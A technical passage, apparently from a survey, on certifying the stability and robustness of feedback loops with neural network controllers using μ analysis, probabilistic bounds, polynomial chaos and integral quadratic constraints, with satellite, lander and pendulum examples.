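Roos and colleagues' most detailed example is a satellite with sloshing fuel and flexible solar panels. The model has 21 states and 17 uncertain parameters: the satellite's inertia, the response time of its reaction wheel, and the size, frequency and damping of five vibrations. The closed loop is provably stable when every parameter varies by up to 11.34%, so they let the parameters vary by up to 11% and examined how much the pointing accuracy could suffer.

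The performance measure is the peak gain from disturbance torque to pointing error, which is 0.0101 for the nominal satellite. A μ-based search took 9 seconds to find a satellite with a peak of 0.0289 at 2.35 rad/s, far from any of the nominal vibration frequencies. Testing 100,000 uniform random samples took 1,300 seconds and found a highest peak of only 0.0111, which wrongly suggested that the uncertainty hardly matters. A sinusoidal disturbance at 2.35 rad/s would cause about 15 times as much pointing error in the satellite found by the search as in the worst random sample.

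STOWAT can bound the probability of this peak. Roos and colleagues used it to bound the probability that the gain exceeds 0.0101 anywhere between 2 and 3 rad/s. In about 100 seconds, the program proved that 99.999% of the uniform distribution meets the requirement and left 0.001% undecided. It didn't prove that any cell violates the requirement. The probability of the peak is therefore at most 0.001%, but it could be far smaller, because they had set the program to stop when the undecided share reached 0.001%.

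By the rule of three, 100,000 samples without a peak above 0.0111 limit the probability of such a peak to 0.003%, at 95% confidence. The guaranteed bound is only three times lower, but it took a thirteenth of the time and can't be wrong because of unlucky draws. The samples alone would also never have revealed that the peak existed.

The cells can be reused with other distributions, since only their probabilities change. With a normal distribution of variance 0.1 on the rescaled parameters, the upper bound falls to 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ %, about 770,000 times lower than before. Roos and colleagues conclude that engineers need not reject the controller if they know the parameters this well, and should otherwise improve it or measure the parameters better. This advice is reasonable, but the bound drops this much only because several parameters are near their limits at once in the undecided cells. If a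 common cause pushed those parameters toward their limits together, the real probability could be much higher.

### What limits the method

As with ordinary μ bounds, the number of uncertain parameters doesn't reliably indicate how hard a problem is. STOWAT left at most 1% undecided after 19 seconds on a hard-disk drive with 23 uncertain parameters, but on a missile with four, it left 8% undecided after 7 seconds and still 2% after 112 seconds. Roos and colleagues consider a model with 20 parameters, of which four are influential, easier than one with eight equally influential parameters, because STOWAT also cuts along the most influential ones.

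Performance is harder to classify than stability. To prove that a whole cell violates a performance limit, the program has to show that even the cell's best member violates it. Evain and colleagues note that μ can't express this directly. STOWAT instead uses a sufficient condition, which can leave more cells undecided.

Evain and colleagues tested the tools on Microcarb, a French satellite for measuring carbon dioxide, after its engineers had finished validating the controllers. For the mode that controls orbital manoeuvres, μ analysis took 17 seconds to place the worst-case gain margin between 13.1 and 13.4 dB, and the upper figure matched the project's own result. STOWAT then calculated the probability that the margin falls below any chosen threshold. Evain and colleagues suggest this probability could help engineers choose between two controllers. In *Extension of Probabilistic Gain, Phase,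 Disk and Delay Margins for Multi-Input Multi-Output*, Somers, Roos and colleagues extend such calculations to loops with several inputs and outputs.

The main drawback on Microcarb was the modelling, because the tools need a linear-fractional model with as few copies of each parameter as possible, and such models are hard to build for realistic satellites. Evain and colleagues also replaced the time delay with a first-order Padé approximation, so their bounds are guaranteed only for the model with that approximation. They recommend using the tools before a Monte Carlo campaign, while the controller is still easy to change.

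### Polynomial chaos

Researchers at Airbus and the Technical University of Dresden have taken a different route to faster probability calculations. Polynomial chaos approximates a system's output by a polynomial in its uncertain parameters:

y(t, δ) ≈ y₀(t)ψ₀(δ) + y₁(t)ψ₁(δ) + … + y_(L-1)(t)ψ_(L-1)(δ)

The ψ are fixed polynomials, chosen to be orthogonal under the assumed distribution. The coefficients y₀, y₁ and so on obey a larger system of equations that contains no uncertain parameters. After simulating this system once, an engineer can calculate the output for any δ by evaluating the polynomial.

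*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis of Drag-Free Attitude Control System using Polynomial Chaos* applies this method to LISA, a planned gravitational-wave observatory of three spacecraft. The paper models one spacecraft, which has to follow a scanning pattern for 39 minutes, with 185 states and 25 uncertain parameters. Polynomials of degree one give each signal 26 coefficients, so the larger system has 4,810 states. Building it and evaluating 20,000 random cases took 24 minutes, compared with 2.3 hours for 20,000 ordinary simulations. For the pointing axis with the most variation, the two methods' means differed by 0.004%, and no case came near the permitted error.

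These results are approximate because the calculation drops all higher-degree terms without bounding their effect, and then samples the polynomial, which adds sampling error. The good agreement on LISA suggests that the output varies smoothly with the parameters. A low-degree polynomial can miss a narrow flaw. For the triangular bump s(δ) from the earlier example, the best degree-one polynomial under a uniform distribution is about 0.0001 + 0.00009δ. It never exceeds 0.0002, although the real bump reaches 2 and destabilises the loop.

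A second paper by the same group, *Polynomial Chaos Approximation for Worst-case Transient Performance of Linear Systems*, combines a guaranteed bound with a sampled estimate. For fixed parameters, a theorem bounds the output at a chosen time for every disturbance of limited energy. Applying it requires solving a differential equation for each parameter value, so Izquierdo Serra and colleagues approximate the solution with degree-two polynomials and sample the approximation. On a satellite with four uncertain parameters, this took 11 minutes instead of 3 hours and 40 minutes. The largest sampled bound was 0.10453 rad, just under the limit of 0.105 rad. That figure is an estimate because it comes from the approximation, and 20,000 samples can't rule out a parameter value whose bound exceeds the limit.

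### Loops that contain a network

The STOWAT and polynomial-chaos results both apply to closed loops that are linear once the parameters are fixed. A loop with a neural controller is linear in this sense only in special cases, such as the bump example, where the network's only input is the constant parameter δ and the loop for each δ is x' = (-1 + s(δ))x.

The cell method works well here. A cell is stable if s stays below 1 throughout it and unstable if s stays above 1. At most two cells of any given size contain an edge of the unstable band, so after 20 rounds of halving, fewer than 100 cells are enough to determine the failure probability (0.005%) to within 0.0002 percentage points. Random testing needed 60,000 draws for a good chance of seeing at least one failure.

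This efficiency depends on knowing the range of s on each cell. To the right of the bump, the outputs of the three ReLU units are large but cancel exactly. A crude bound that lets each unit vary independently ignores this cancellation, so it would need tens of thousands of cells to prove that no failures occur there.

Most neural controllers also take the state as an input, so their effective gain changes as the state moves. Fixing the parameters doesn't make such a loop linear, so μ can't be used to classify its cells. Katz and colleagues' bound for collision-avoidance networks avoids this problem by dividing the states instead of the parameters, but the number of cells in a regular grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. For a plant with many state variables, the analysis needs a description of the network that holds for every state the plant can reach.

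## Bounding the network by quadratic constraints

A stability proof replaces each activation function with a simpler property and holds for every function with that property. The property is usually an inequality quadratic in the activation's input v and output w, because software can then combine it with a quadratic Lyapunov function in a single linear matrix inequality.

### Sector bounds

A sector bound keeps a function's graph between two lines through the origin. A function lies in the sector [α, β] if every input v and its output w satisfy

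(w - αv)(βv - w) ≥ 0

For nonzero v, this means the ratio k = w/v lies between α and β. ReLU and tanh both lie in the sector [0, 1].

Consider the loop

x' = (0.5 + δ)x - 2tanh(x)

with |δ| ≤ 0.5. If we write tanh(x) as kx, the loop becomes x' = (0.5 + δ - 2k)x. The sector [0, 1] allows k = 0, which amounts to switching the controller off, and the state then grows for every δ above -0.5. So the global sector bound proves nothing about this loop. No other global argument could succeed either. When δ = 0.5, the loop has an equilibrium near x = 1.915, where 2tanh(x) equals x, and every state beyond it grows.

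A local sector bound, which holds only for inputs up to a certain size, works much better. The ratio tanh(x)/x falls as |x| grows, so tanh lies in the sector [tanh(r)/r, 1] for |x| ≤ r. If r is below 1.915, the lower limit is above 1/2, and 0.5 + δ - 2k is negative for every permitted δ and k. Every state with |x| < 1.915 therefore returns to zero. The threshold is exact, because the state 1.915 is an equilibrium when δ = 0.5.

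### One inequality for the whole loop

Checking ratios by hand works for one state and one unit. For larger loops, the standard method is to add the constraints to V' with positive weights, called multipliers. In the example, let V = x², q = δx and w = tanh(x), and take |x| ≤ 1.51, where tanh lies in the sector [0.6, 1]. Multiplying out the brackets confirms that

V' + 2(0.25x² - q²) + 10(w - 0.6x)(x - w) = -0.4x² - 2(q - 0.5x)² - 10(w - 0.6x)²

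Both terms added to V' are at least zero, and the right-hand side is at most -0.4x², so V' ≤ -0.4x². The software has to find multipliers like the 2 and the 10. Here, suitable ones exist whenever the sector's lower limit is above 1/2, so the method covers every case the direct argument does. It also proves slightly more, because the calculation uses only q² ≤ 0.25x² at each instant and therefore still holds if δ changes with time.

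For a general loop in linear-fractional form, x' = Ax + Bw and v = Cx + Dw, where w now collects the outputs of all the uncertain and nonlinear blocks. With V = xᵀPx, the condition becomes

[AᵀP + PA, PB; BᵀP, 0] + [C, D; 0, I]ᵀ Π [C, D; 0, I] < 0

where P must be positive definite and semicolons separate rows. The first matrix represents V'. The matrix Π contains the constraints, already weighted by their multipliers. If the plant's uncertain blocks amplify by at most α and the activations lie in the sector [0, 1], Π stands for the expression

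α²vₚᵀΛₚvₚ - wₚᵀΛₚwₚ + 2wₖᵀΛₖ(vₖ - wₖ)

The subscript p marks the plant's signals and k the controller's. Λₚ and Λₖ are diagonal matrices of nonnegative multipliers, one for each uncertain channel and one for each activation. The condition is linear in P, Λₚ and Λₖ, so it is an LMI. Junnarkar and colleagues use this form but allow the left-hand side to have zero eigenvalues. Their version guarantees only that deviations stay bounded, while the strict inequality also guarantees that they decay.

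Blocks with memory need a weaker kind of constraint. A neglected vibration can store energy and release it later, so its output may briefly exceed any fixed multiple of its input. An integral quadratic constraint (IQC) requires only that the sum over time be nonnegative. For a block that amplifies the energy of signals by less than α², it is

∫₀ᵀ (α²v² - w²) dt ≥ 0

An IQC is hard if it holds for every end time T, and soft if it only has to hold over infinite time. Hard IQCs can replace constraints that hold at each instant, because the LMI argument can be integrated from 0 to T.

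### A controller that learns while it runs

Around 2000, researchers at Colorado State University wanted a neural controller to learn by trial and error on a working plant without ever destabilising it. Their network ran in parallel with a conventional controller and added a correction to its command. Kretchmar (2000), in *A Synthesis of Reinforcement Learning and Robust Control Theory*, wrote the gain of each tanh unit as 0.5 + 0.5δ and treated δ as an uncertainty between -1 and 1, which covers exactly the gains from 0 to 1. A simpler range centred on zero, from -1 to 1, would have been twice as wide.

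Kretchmar analysed the result with both μ and IQCs, but only the IQC analysis proves stability. His μ theorem requires a test that remains valid for nonlinear and time-varying blocks. Such tests use the same scaling matrix at every frequency, but the MATLAB toolbox he used chose a new one at each frequency, which is valid only if δ is linear and doesn't change with time. Kretchmar acknowledges that his application of the theorem is therefore flawed, and that one can construct unstable systems that pass the test. He still found the test a good indicator in practice. The IQC software of the time was an unsupported beta version and took longer to run, but its guarantee applied to the network.

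A spring shows why the distinction matters. Let

x'' + 0.2x' + (1 + 2k)x = 0

with k between 0 and 1. The spring is stable for every constant k, so a μ analysis that treats k as a fixed real parameter certifies it. Now suppose k is 0 whenever the mass moves away from the centre and 1 whenever it moves back. The spring then pulls harder on the way in than it resisted on the way out, and the speed at the centre grows by about 36% with each half-swing.

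This danger applies to a learning controller because it changes its own gains. Kretchmar points out that proving stability before and after a weight update doesn't prove it for the transition. The group therefore added IQCs that limit how far and how fast the weights can move. *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Static and Dynamic Stability*, by Anderson, Young and colleagues, describes the procedure. The IQC analysis finds a box of weights within which learning is safe, the network learns until its weights reach the edge, and the analysis then searches for a new box around the current weights.

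They tested this on a simulated distillation column whose behaviour differed from the model. The conventional controller designed for the model had a summed squared error of 0.646, and a robust controller had 0.286. Adding the constrained learner to the robust controller reduced the error to 0.243. Learning without the constraints eventually performed equally well, but went through periods of instability first. The 15% improvement over the robust controller is modest, and the result is interesting mainly because the loop kept its guarantee throughout.

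### Using the slope as well as the sector

Suppose now that the spring's extra force comes from a fixed tanh unit, so that x'' + 0.2x' + x + 2tanh(x) = 0. The system's energy can only fall, and every motion dies out. The sector bound [0, 1] alone isn't enough to prove this, because it also allows the gain that switches between 0 and 1 in step with the motion. The proof must also use the fact that tanh doesn't change over time.

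A slope restriction supplies this information. A function has slope restricted to [0, 1] if, for any two different inputs a and b,

0 ≤ (φ(a) - φ(b))/(a - b) ≤ 1

ReLU and tanh both satisfy this. It compares the function's values at two inputs, which may occur at different times. For an odd function such as tanh, and signals of finite energy, it implies

∫ (v(t) - w(t))w(t) dt ≥ |∫ (v(t) - w(t))w(t - τ) dt|

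for every delay τ. Loosely, the output of such a function matches its present input at least as well as it matches any delayed copy. A gain that switches at the right moments can violate this inequality, so adding the inequality to the analysis excludes the dangerous cases.

Weighted combinations of these inequalities over many delays are called Zames-Falb multipliers. In the LMI, a filter replaces a constant multiplier. Anderson and colleagues use the Zames-Falb multiplier 1 + p/(s + 1) and let the software choose p between -1 and 1. The Kalman-Yakubovich-Popov lemma then converts the condition, which must hold at every frequency, into one LMI. This avoids the frequency grids that can make a μ analysis unsound.

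The filter Anderson and colleagues use can't certify the lightly damped spring. At a frequency of √2, the proof needs a phase shift of at least 58 degrees, and this filter supplies at most 20. Another Zames-Falb multiplier, built on a filter ten times as fast, does certify it. Richer families of filters certify more loops, but each filter adds states to the LMI.

### Local analysis of a deep network

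In a network with several layers, the range over which a unit's local sector must hold depends on the layers before it. In a method Yin, Seiler and Arcak published in 2022, the analyst chooses limits on the inputs to the first layer and passes them through the network to obtain limits for every later unit. For example, if the first tanh unit's input stays within ±1, its output stays within ±0.762. If the next unit receives twice that output, its input stays within ±1.523, so its ratio of output to input is at least 0.597. The analyst then combines all the local sectors in an LMI.

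These sectors are valid only while the state satisfies the chosen limits. The method therefore also requires the ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ 1 to lie where the limits hold. Since the ellipsoid is a sublevel set of V, trajectories stay inside it and the sectors remain valid.

A simple model of balancing a pole is x₁' = x₂ and x₂' = x₁ + u, with the controller u = -3tanh(x₁ + x₂). Writing v for x₁ + x₂ gives

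v' = v - 3tanh(v) and x₁' = v - x₁

For |v| ≤ 1.915, the ratio tanh(v)/v is at least 1/2, so V = v² + x₁²/2 satisfies V' ≤ -v² + x₁v - x₁², which is negative except at the origin. The largest certified ellipse, V = 3.67, just touches the lines v = ±1.915. The true region of attraction is the infinite strip |v| < 2.985. For example, the state (3, -3) has v = 0 and returns to the origin, but V is 4.5 there, so it lies outside the certified ellipse. Choosing V = v² + x₁²/10 gives a longer ellipse that contains it.

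Looser limits on the first layer allow a larger ellipsoid, but they also widen the sectors, and if the sectors are too wide, the LMI has no solution. The analyst usually has to try several limits to find the largest region the method can certify.

### Two ReLU units that cancel

For ReLU, a local sector around the origin is no tighter than the global one. The ratio w/v is 0 for any negative input and 1 for any positive input, however small, so the sector is [0, 1] on every interval around zero.

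Take the controller

u = -k(ReLU(x) - ReLU(-x))

which equals -kx for every x. If we give each unit its own ratio between 0 and 1, the controller becomes u = -k(k₁ + k₂)x. Its gain can then be anything from 0 to 2k, although the true gain is always k. Since 0 is included, these sector bounds can't certify any unstable plant, no matter how large k is. Calafiore and El Ghaoui warn that global sector conditions can be conservative for just this combination, a ReLU network and an unstable plant.

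The missing information is that a ReLU output is never negative and never below its input. For two units this gives two more quadratic inequalities, w₁w₂ ≥ 0 and (w₁ - v₁)(w₂ - v₂) ≥ 0. They are enough here. With v₁ = x and v₂ = -x,

(w₁ - w₂ - x)² = -w₁(x - w₁) - w₂(-x - w₂) - w₁w₂ - (w₁ - x)(w₂ + x)

The sector bounds make the first two products on the right nonnegative, and the new inequalities do the same for the last two. The square on the left therefore can't be positive, so w₁ - w₂ = x and the controller is exactly -kx. An LMI that includes all four inequalities can certify the loop x' = ax + u for every a below k.

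The extra inequalities link pairs of units, so their number grows with the square of the number of units. A network with 128 ReLU units has 8,128 pairs. Leaving out some pairs saves time and keeps the proof sound, but it can loosen the bound if the effects of the units in an omitted pair cancel.

### Certificates for implicit controllers

The same LMI covers implicit networks, because D can be any matrix. Calafiore and El Ghaoui first check that the network is well posed and then solve the LMI. They work mainly in discrete time. They can also include a cost in the inequality, and a solution P then bounds the total cost from any initial state x₀ by x₀ᵀPx₀.

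Their example is the unstable plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u with two interconnected units. The activation is a leaky ReLU that halves negative inputs. They obtain a cost bound of 1.3006x₀², which is 21% above the exact cost of 1.0744x₀².

The leak makes this possible. Without the connections between the units, the controller is u = -0.7φ(x) + 0.7φ(-x). Since the leaky ReLU lies in the sector [0.5, 1], the gain in the analysis ranges from 0.7 to 1.4, and every gain in that range stabilises the plant. With an ordinary ReLU, the controller would be the cancelling pair with k = 0.7. The real loop, x⁺ = 0.5x, would be stable, but the sector bounds would again allow zero gain.

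When the network has biases, the analysis needs the slope restriction, because a sector bound around the origin does not constrain deviations from another equilibrium. A function with slope between 0 and 1 lies in the sector [0, 1] around every point on its graph, so the same LMI applies to the deviations.

Calafiore and El Ghaoui also prove by direct calculation that a small network can beat every linear controller on the plant x⁺ = 1.5x + u when the command can't exceed 1 in magnitude. For initial states uniform on [-1, 1], the expected sum of squared states is 0.361 with a two-unit ReLU network and at least 0.417 with any linear controller that respects the limit, even one with memory. The network is the linear controller u = -1.5x cut off at ±1, so its advantage comes from allowing the command to saturate. No global LMI could certify this loop, because it diverges from every initial state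 beyond 2 in magnitude.

### Training with a guaranteed margin

All of these methods check a finished controller. Designing and certifying a controller together is harder, because the LMI then contains products of the unknown weights with P and the multipliers, which make it nonconvex. Junnarkar and colleagues make the problem convex again by changing variables and holding the multipliers for the plant's uncertainty fixed. Their training alternates between an ordinary reinforcement-learning step, which improves the controller's reward, and an LMI check of whether the new controller still has the required stability margin. If the check fails, they replace the controller with a nearby certified one.

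They require a disk margin of 0.353. The disk margin is the limit α on combined gain and phase errors at the plant's input, and it was 2/3 in the earlier example. This margin covers any gain factor between 0.70 and 1.43, or about 3 decibels either way, and any phase shift up to 20 degrees. Their IQC also covers errors that are nonlinear or vary with time, so the guarantee is stronger than a classical margin and harder to achieve.

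They tested the method in simulation on a cart that carries a flexible rod one metre long. The reward, which can't exceed 4,000, is higher when the rod and cart stay near the target and the force stays small. The certified network, with 16 tanh units, reached about 2,250. A linear controller with the same guaranteed margin reached about 1,500, and two networks without any guarantee reached about 3,000. The certified network's reward was higher than the linear controller's by about half the difference between the linear controller and the networks without a guarantee. These are averages over only three training runs per controller.

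The margin applies to a simplified plant, because the LMI used a model with a rigid rod, whereas training used the flexible one. Junnarkar and colleagues present this as demonstrating design with a simpler model, which is normal practice, but the margin isn't large enough to cover the difference between the two models. From the masses they give, a push of one newton on the cart initially accelerates the rigid model's output forward at 0.83 m/s². In the flexible model, the same push accelerates the tip of the rod backward at 0.11 m/s². At very high frequencies, the flexible plant's response is therefore about -0.13 times the rigid plant's, which is far outside the range the margin allows.

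The simulation also limits the force to 20 newtons, which cuts any command above about 29 newtons by more than 30% and again exceeds the margin. The controller performed well on the flexible rod in simulation, so that loop may be stable, but the certificate doesn't prove it. A proof would need the flexible model in the LMI, or an IQC that allows large errors at high frequencies.

### Staying close to a trusted loop

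A stable controller can still follow its target badly. In *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Through Keep-Close Approach*, Zenati, Aouf and colleagues (2023) bound how far a loop with a neural network controller can stray from a reference loop whose controller engineers already trust. Zenati and Aouf (2026) published the journal version under the same title.

The method subtracts the equations of the two loops and analyses the difference. Both loops must start from the same state, so the difference starts at zero. The gap between the two commands has two sources. One is the training error, meaning the difference between the network and the trusted controller when both receive the same measurement. The other is the network's reaction to the difference in measurements, which equals that difference multiplied by a slope of the network. The analysis places limits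 on the slopes and assumes hard IQCs for the training error and the plant's uncertainty. An LMI then gives a number γ for which

‖y - ŷ‖ ≤ γ√(‖y‖² + ‖ŷ‖²)

Here y is the neural loop's output, ŷ is the reference output, and ‖y‖² is the integral of y² over time.

For a robot arm with one joint, Zenati and colleagues obtain γ = 0.0567. Two simulations gave ratios of about 0.045 and 0.051, so the bound is close to the loop's actual behavior. It implies that the deviation is at most 12% of the reference output, measured over the whole motion.

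The assumptions behind this figure are harder to justify. The plant's nonlinearity is θ - sin θ, where θ is the arm's angle, and Zenati and colleagues place it in the sector [0, 0.364]. This holds only up to 90 degrees, so a complete proof would also have to show that the arm never goes further. The researchers read the limit on the training error, 0.2, from a graph. A quadratic constraint between this error and the reference angle would require the error to be zero when the angle is zero, which a limit on its size doesn't ensure.

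Zenati and colleagues' larger example is a Mars lander that uses guidance from the Apollo programme. The network has three hidden layers of 40 units. The bounds on the deviation from the reference range from 9.9% to 19.9% for the three position coordinates and from 1.2% to 2.4% for the velocities. They show two simulated descents and report that the lander stayed within the bounds in both, although they label one a failed landing. A landing can fail within the bounds because one horizontal coordinate starts 5.6 kilometres from the target, and a 10% deviation at that distance is more than 500 metres.

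## Neural components that do not fit these models

The loops in the previous sections contain tanh or ReLU layers with fixed weights, and the controller usually receives direct measurements of the state. Many practical controllers contain other components. An engineer can always put such a component into Δ as one large block, but this helps only if the block satisfies a quadratic constraint tight enough to rule out instability.

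| Component | Exact linear-fractional form with simple blocks? | Useful quadratic constraint? | What causes trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh and ReLU layers | Yes | Yes, sector and slope [0, 1] | The constraint also allows zero gain |
| Biases | Yes, as weights on a constant input | Yes, for differences between trajectories | The equilibrium moves |
| Products of signals (gating, attention) | Yes, if one factor goes into Δ | Only over a limited range | The slope grows with the signals |
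| Softmax | Only as one coupled block | Yes, slope between 0 and 1/2 | Little by itself |
| Normalisation | No | Yes, but very loose | Small differences are greatly amplified |
| Discontinuous policy | No | Only a lower limit on the gain | The gain is infinite at the switching point |
| Randomised policy | No | Only on average, or if the noise has a limit | The command is not a function of the measurement |
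| Camera input | No | No | There is no compact model from state to image |
| Weights that change during operation | Yes, with each weight as an uncertain parameter | Yes, within a box of weights | Δ grows, and the box needs repeated checks |
| Learned plant model | Yes, with the usual activations | Yes for the model, but not for its error | The proof concerns the model |

Biases are the easiest of these components to handle. Subtracting the equilibrium removes them, but only if the engineer knows where the equilibrium is. In the loop x' = ax - 2x + 0.5, it lies at 0.5/(2 - a), which ranges from 0.33 to 1 as a goes from 0.5 to 1.5. The difference between two trajectories of the same plant obeys an equation without the bias, so it shrinks at a rate that doesn't depend on where the equilibrium is.

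Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, base their certificates on such differences. They prove that the trajectories may approach each other without approaching a fixed point. For example, in the system x⁺ = (0.5 + δ)x + 1, where δ alternates between -0.1 and 0.1, any two trajectories move at least 40% closer at each step, but they all end up alternating between about 1.84 and 2.11.

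### Attention, gates and softmax

Attention, the central operation of the transformer architecture, computes a weighted average of its inputs, with weights that depend on the inputs themselves. Suppose a controller averages its latest measurement a and its previous measurement b, with weights proportional to e^(a²) and e^(ab). The result always lies between a and b, but its slope with respect to a, at a = 0, is 1/2 + b²/4. With b = 10, moving a from 0 to 0.1 moves the output from 5 to 7.3.

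No single slope limit holds for all inputs, because b can be arbitrarily large. The limit on size holds everywhere, but it allows an output of zero, so it isn't enough to prove that the controller stabilises an unstable plant. If both measurements stay between -1 and 1, the slope with respect to a stays below 1.6. A proof that uses this figure must also show that the measurements never leave that range.

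Gates, which many recurrent networks use to control their memory, have the same problem. A gate multiplies a signal by a number between 0 and 1 that another part of the network computes. The product stays in the sector [0, 1] relative to the signal, but its slope with respect to the gate's own input grows with the signal.

Softmax turns scores z₁, z₂ and so on into attention weights by dividing each e^(zᵢ) by the sum of them all. It is easier to handle than the multiplication that follows it. With two scores, the weights are (1 ± tanh((z₁ - z₂)/2))/2, so softmax is a tanh unit. With any number of scores, a change p in the scores and the resulting change q in the weights satisfy the quadratic constraint qᵀ(p - 2q) ≥ 0 for all inputs.

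Calafiore and El Ghaoui say that an implicit model can represent a transformer. But their stability theorems don't cover transformers, because the theorems assume that φ acts on each entry separately and never increases the distance between two inputs.

In *Generalizable Optimal Control with Transformers*, Bin Mohaya, AL-Sunni and colleagues (2026) try to certify a transformer in a closed loop. They trained it to imitate the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), the linear controller that minimises a quadratic cost for a linear plant. They prove that the state stays in a bounded region if the difference between the transformer's command and the LQR's is small enough. They don't calculate the constants in this result for any of their plants.

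That result can't apply to a plant that is unstable without control. Bin Mohaya and colleagues bound the error by adding the maximum size of the transformer's output to the maximum size of the LQR's. A controller that always outputs zero would also satisfy this bound, so a proof that relies on it can't show that an unstable plant stays in a bounded region. The bound also doesn't depend on how accurately the transformer has learned to imitate the LQR.

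The certificate they use in practice is statistical. For each of 28 linear plants, with physical parameters varied by up to 10%, they took the largest excess cost in 200 simulations as a threshold, then ran 1,000 new simulations. At 95% confidence, at most 3.1% of runs exceed the threshold for any given plant. For 20 of the plants, the threshold is less than 10% above the optimal cost, but for an inverted pendulum it is about 12 times the optimal cost.

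### Normalisation, switching and random commands

Transformers also use layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of a layer's entries and divides the result by √(variance + ε). For a layer with the two entries v and -v, the first output is v/√(v² + ε). With ε = 0.00001, a common setting, the slope is 316 at v = 0. The ratio of output to input is about 1 at v = 1 and approaches 0 as v grows, so a sector that covers all inputs has to run from 0 to 316. Without ε, the function is undefined at v = 0.

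A discontinuous policy has no upper limit on its gain. If a controller for the plant x' = x + u outputs -1 when x is positive and 1 when x is negative, its gain is 1/|x|, which grows without limit near zero. In continuous time, V = x² still falls whenever 0 < |x| < 1. But if the controller acts only every 0.1 time units, so that roughly x⁺ = 1.1x + 0.1u, a state near zero usually jumps from side to side and never settles, although it stays within 0.1 of zero. Networks that choose the command with the highest score also switch abruptly between commands. Katz and colleagues' method handles this by considering every command the network could choose in each cell.

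A randomised policy draws its command from a distribution that the network computes, so the same measurement can produce different commands. In the loop x⁺ = 0.9x + 0.1n, where n is standard normal noise, the state has a long-run standard deviation of only 0.23. But normal noise is unbounded, so the state eventually leaves any bounded region. A certificate can instead bound the average of V or the probability of leaving within a given time. Developers can also make the policy deterministic after training by using the distribution's mean as the command.

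### Cameras and learned plant models

A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels contains 921,600 numbers, and an input this large is a difficulty in itself. A more basic difficulty is that the closed loop includes the step from the physical state to the image, which depends on lighting, weather, dirt on the lens and the appearance of everything in view. No short set of equations describes this step, so the engineer has no model of it to put into M or Δ.

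Engineers can replace the camera and the network that interprets its images with an assumption about their combined error. For the plant x' = x + u, if the network estimates the state as x + e, the controller u = -2(x + e) gives x' = -x - 2e. If |e| never exceeds 0.05, the state ends up within 0.1 of zero. This proof is sound, but it doesn't rule out images for which the error exceeds 0.05, and the rare failure may be one of them.

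Learned plant models raise a similar problem. A network that predicts the plant's next state can go into a linear-fractional model just as a controller can, even when the network's outputs multiply the state. Shah and Cortés treat these products as uncertainties within a chosen region of states. Their controller uses the parts of this uncertainty that it can calculate from the measured state, so it can do more than a fixed linear controller. The guarantee is local and conservative, and it applies to the learned model.

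In *Robust Control Design and Analysis for Nonlinear Systems with Uncertain Initial Conditions*, Sinha and Farhood (2025) train a network to map the state into a higher-dimensional space where the dynamics are simpler. The resulting model is linear in its state, with coefficients that depend on parameters calculated from that state. If this dependence is rational, the model has a linear-fractional form. On a small unmanned aircraft and a double pendulum, the learned models were more accurate than ordinary linearised ones and led to better controllers.

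The guarantees carry over to the real plant only if the approximation errors are small enough. Sinha and Farhood suggest judging the errors by the training loss, or by an approximate gain calculated from a varied set of inputs and starting states. Both are estimates from samples, so they could miss a narrow region where the model is wrong. A complete proof would have to bound the model's error and include it in Δ.

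### Weights that change during operation

If a controller learns while it runs, each weight becomes a time-varying parameter that multiplies a signal. A recurrent network with 30 fully connected units has 900 such weights. The Colorado State group's method handles the changing weights by certifying one box of weight values after another.

In *Stability Analysis of Recurrent Neural Networks with Applications*, Knight (2008) found a practical weakness in this method. His simplest example is a mass on a spring with a conventional controller and one tanh unit in parallel, so only two weights can change. The certified boxes are smallest near the boundary beyond which the analysis can't prove stability. Learning often drives the weights towards this boundary, where each box permits only a small change and the controller has to solve more and more LMIs.

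The analysis also gives an upper bound on the loop's gain, which rises steeply near the boundary. Knight uses information from the analysis to push the weights away from the boundary. This reduces the number of computationally intensive checks but adds many smaller calculations. It can also keep the network from reaching its best weights, which, as Knight points out, may lie near the boundary.

### Linearising the network

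One way to avoid these difficulties is to replace the whole network with its linear approximation at the equilibrium and then run μ analysis. If the network is differentiable there and the equilibrium doesn't move with the uncertain parameters, this proves local stability, meaning that for each fixed set of parameter values in the uncertainty set, trajectories that start close enough to the equilibrium return to it.

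The linear analysis doesn't determine how close to the equilibrium the loop must start to converge to it. Take the loop x' = ax - tanh(2x), whose linear approximation is x' = (a - 2)x. For any a below 2, the approximation converges to zero from every starting state, but the loop's true region of attraction ends at |x| = 0.957 for a = 1, at 0.20 for a = 1.9 and at 0.061 for a = 1.99.

A ReLU network may not have a linear approximation at the equilibrium. If it has no biases, every unit is at its kink when the input is zero. For example, with the plant x' = -x + u and the controller u = 3·ReLU(x), every positive state grows as e^(2t). Automatic differentiation software usually sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0, so it would return the stable loop x' = -x.

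Linearisation is still useful for finding bad controllers, because an eigenvalue with positive real part proves that the equilibrium is unstable. In *Neural Network Optimal Feedback Control with Guaranteed Local Stability*, Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang (2022) trained networks to imitate optimal controllers and found that some accurate networks failed even this test. In one simulation of a fixed-wing aircraft, the network followed the optimal trajectory closely, then suddenly lost stability and settled in the wrong steady state.

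A proof can also combine linearisation with another method. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* uses the linear approximation near the equilibrium, with a condition that accounts for the neglected nonlinear terms. A satisfiability solver, a program that searches for a violation or proves there is none, then checks the rest of the region. If either check fails, the controller goes back to training.

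The bump example shows that linearising in a parameter can miss an instability. The loop x' = (-1 + s(δ))x is already linear in x. Both s and its slope are zero at δ = 0, so linearising in δ gives x' = -x for every δ. Then μ is zero, which implies an infinite margin, but the real loop becomes unstable just above δ = 0.29995. No rational function of δ can equal s, because a rational function that is zero on an interval is zero everywhere.

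The model does fit if we divide the range of δ at the three kinks. On the two outer pieces, s is zero and the loop is x' = -x. On the rising side of the bump, the loop is x' = dx, where d increases linearly from -1 to 1, so the loop is unstable on half of this piece. The falling side is its mirror image. Four simple calculations, one for each piece, therefore determine exactly where the loop is stable over the whole range.

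Larger networks can have far too many pieces to check one by one. A single layer of 64 ReLU units with four inputs can have up to 679,121 pieces. If the inputs include the state, stability on each piece also isn't enough, because trajectories cross between pieces. Practical methods therefore try to bound many pieces at once and split only where the bound is too loose.

### How large the network can be

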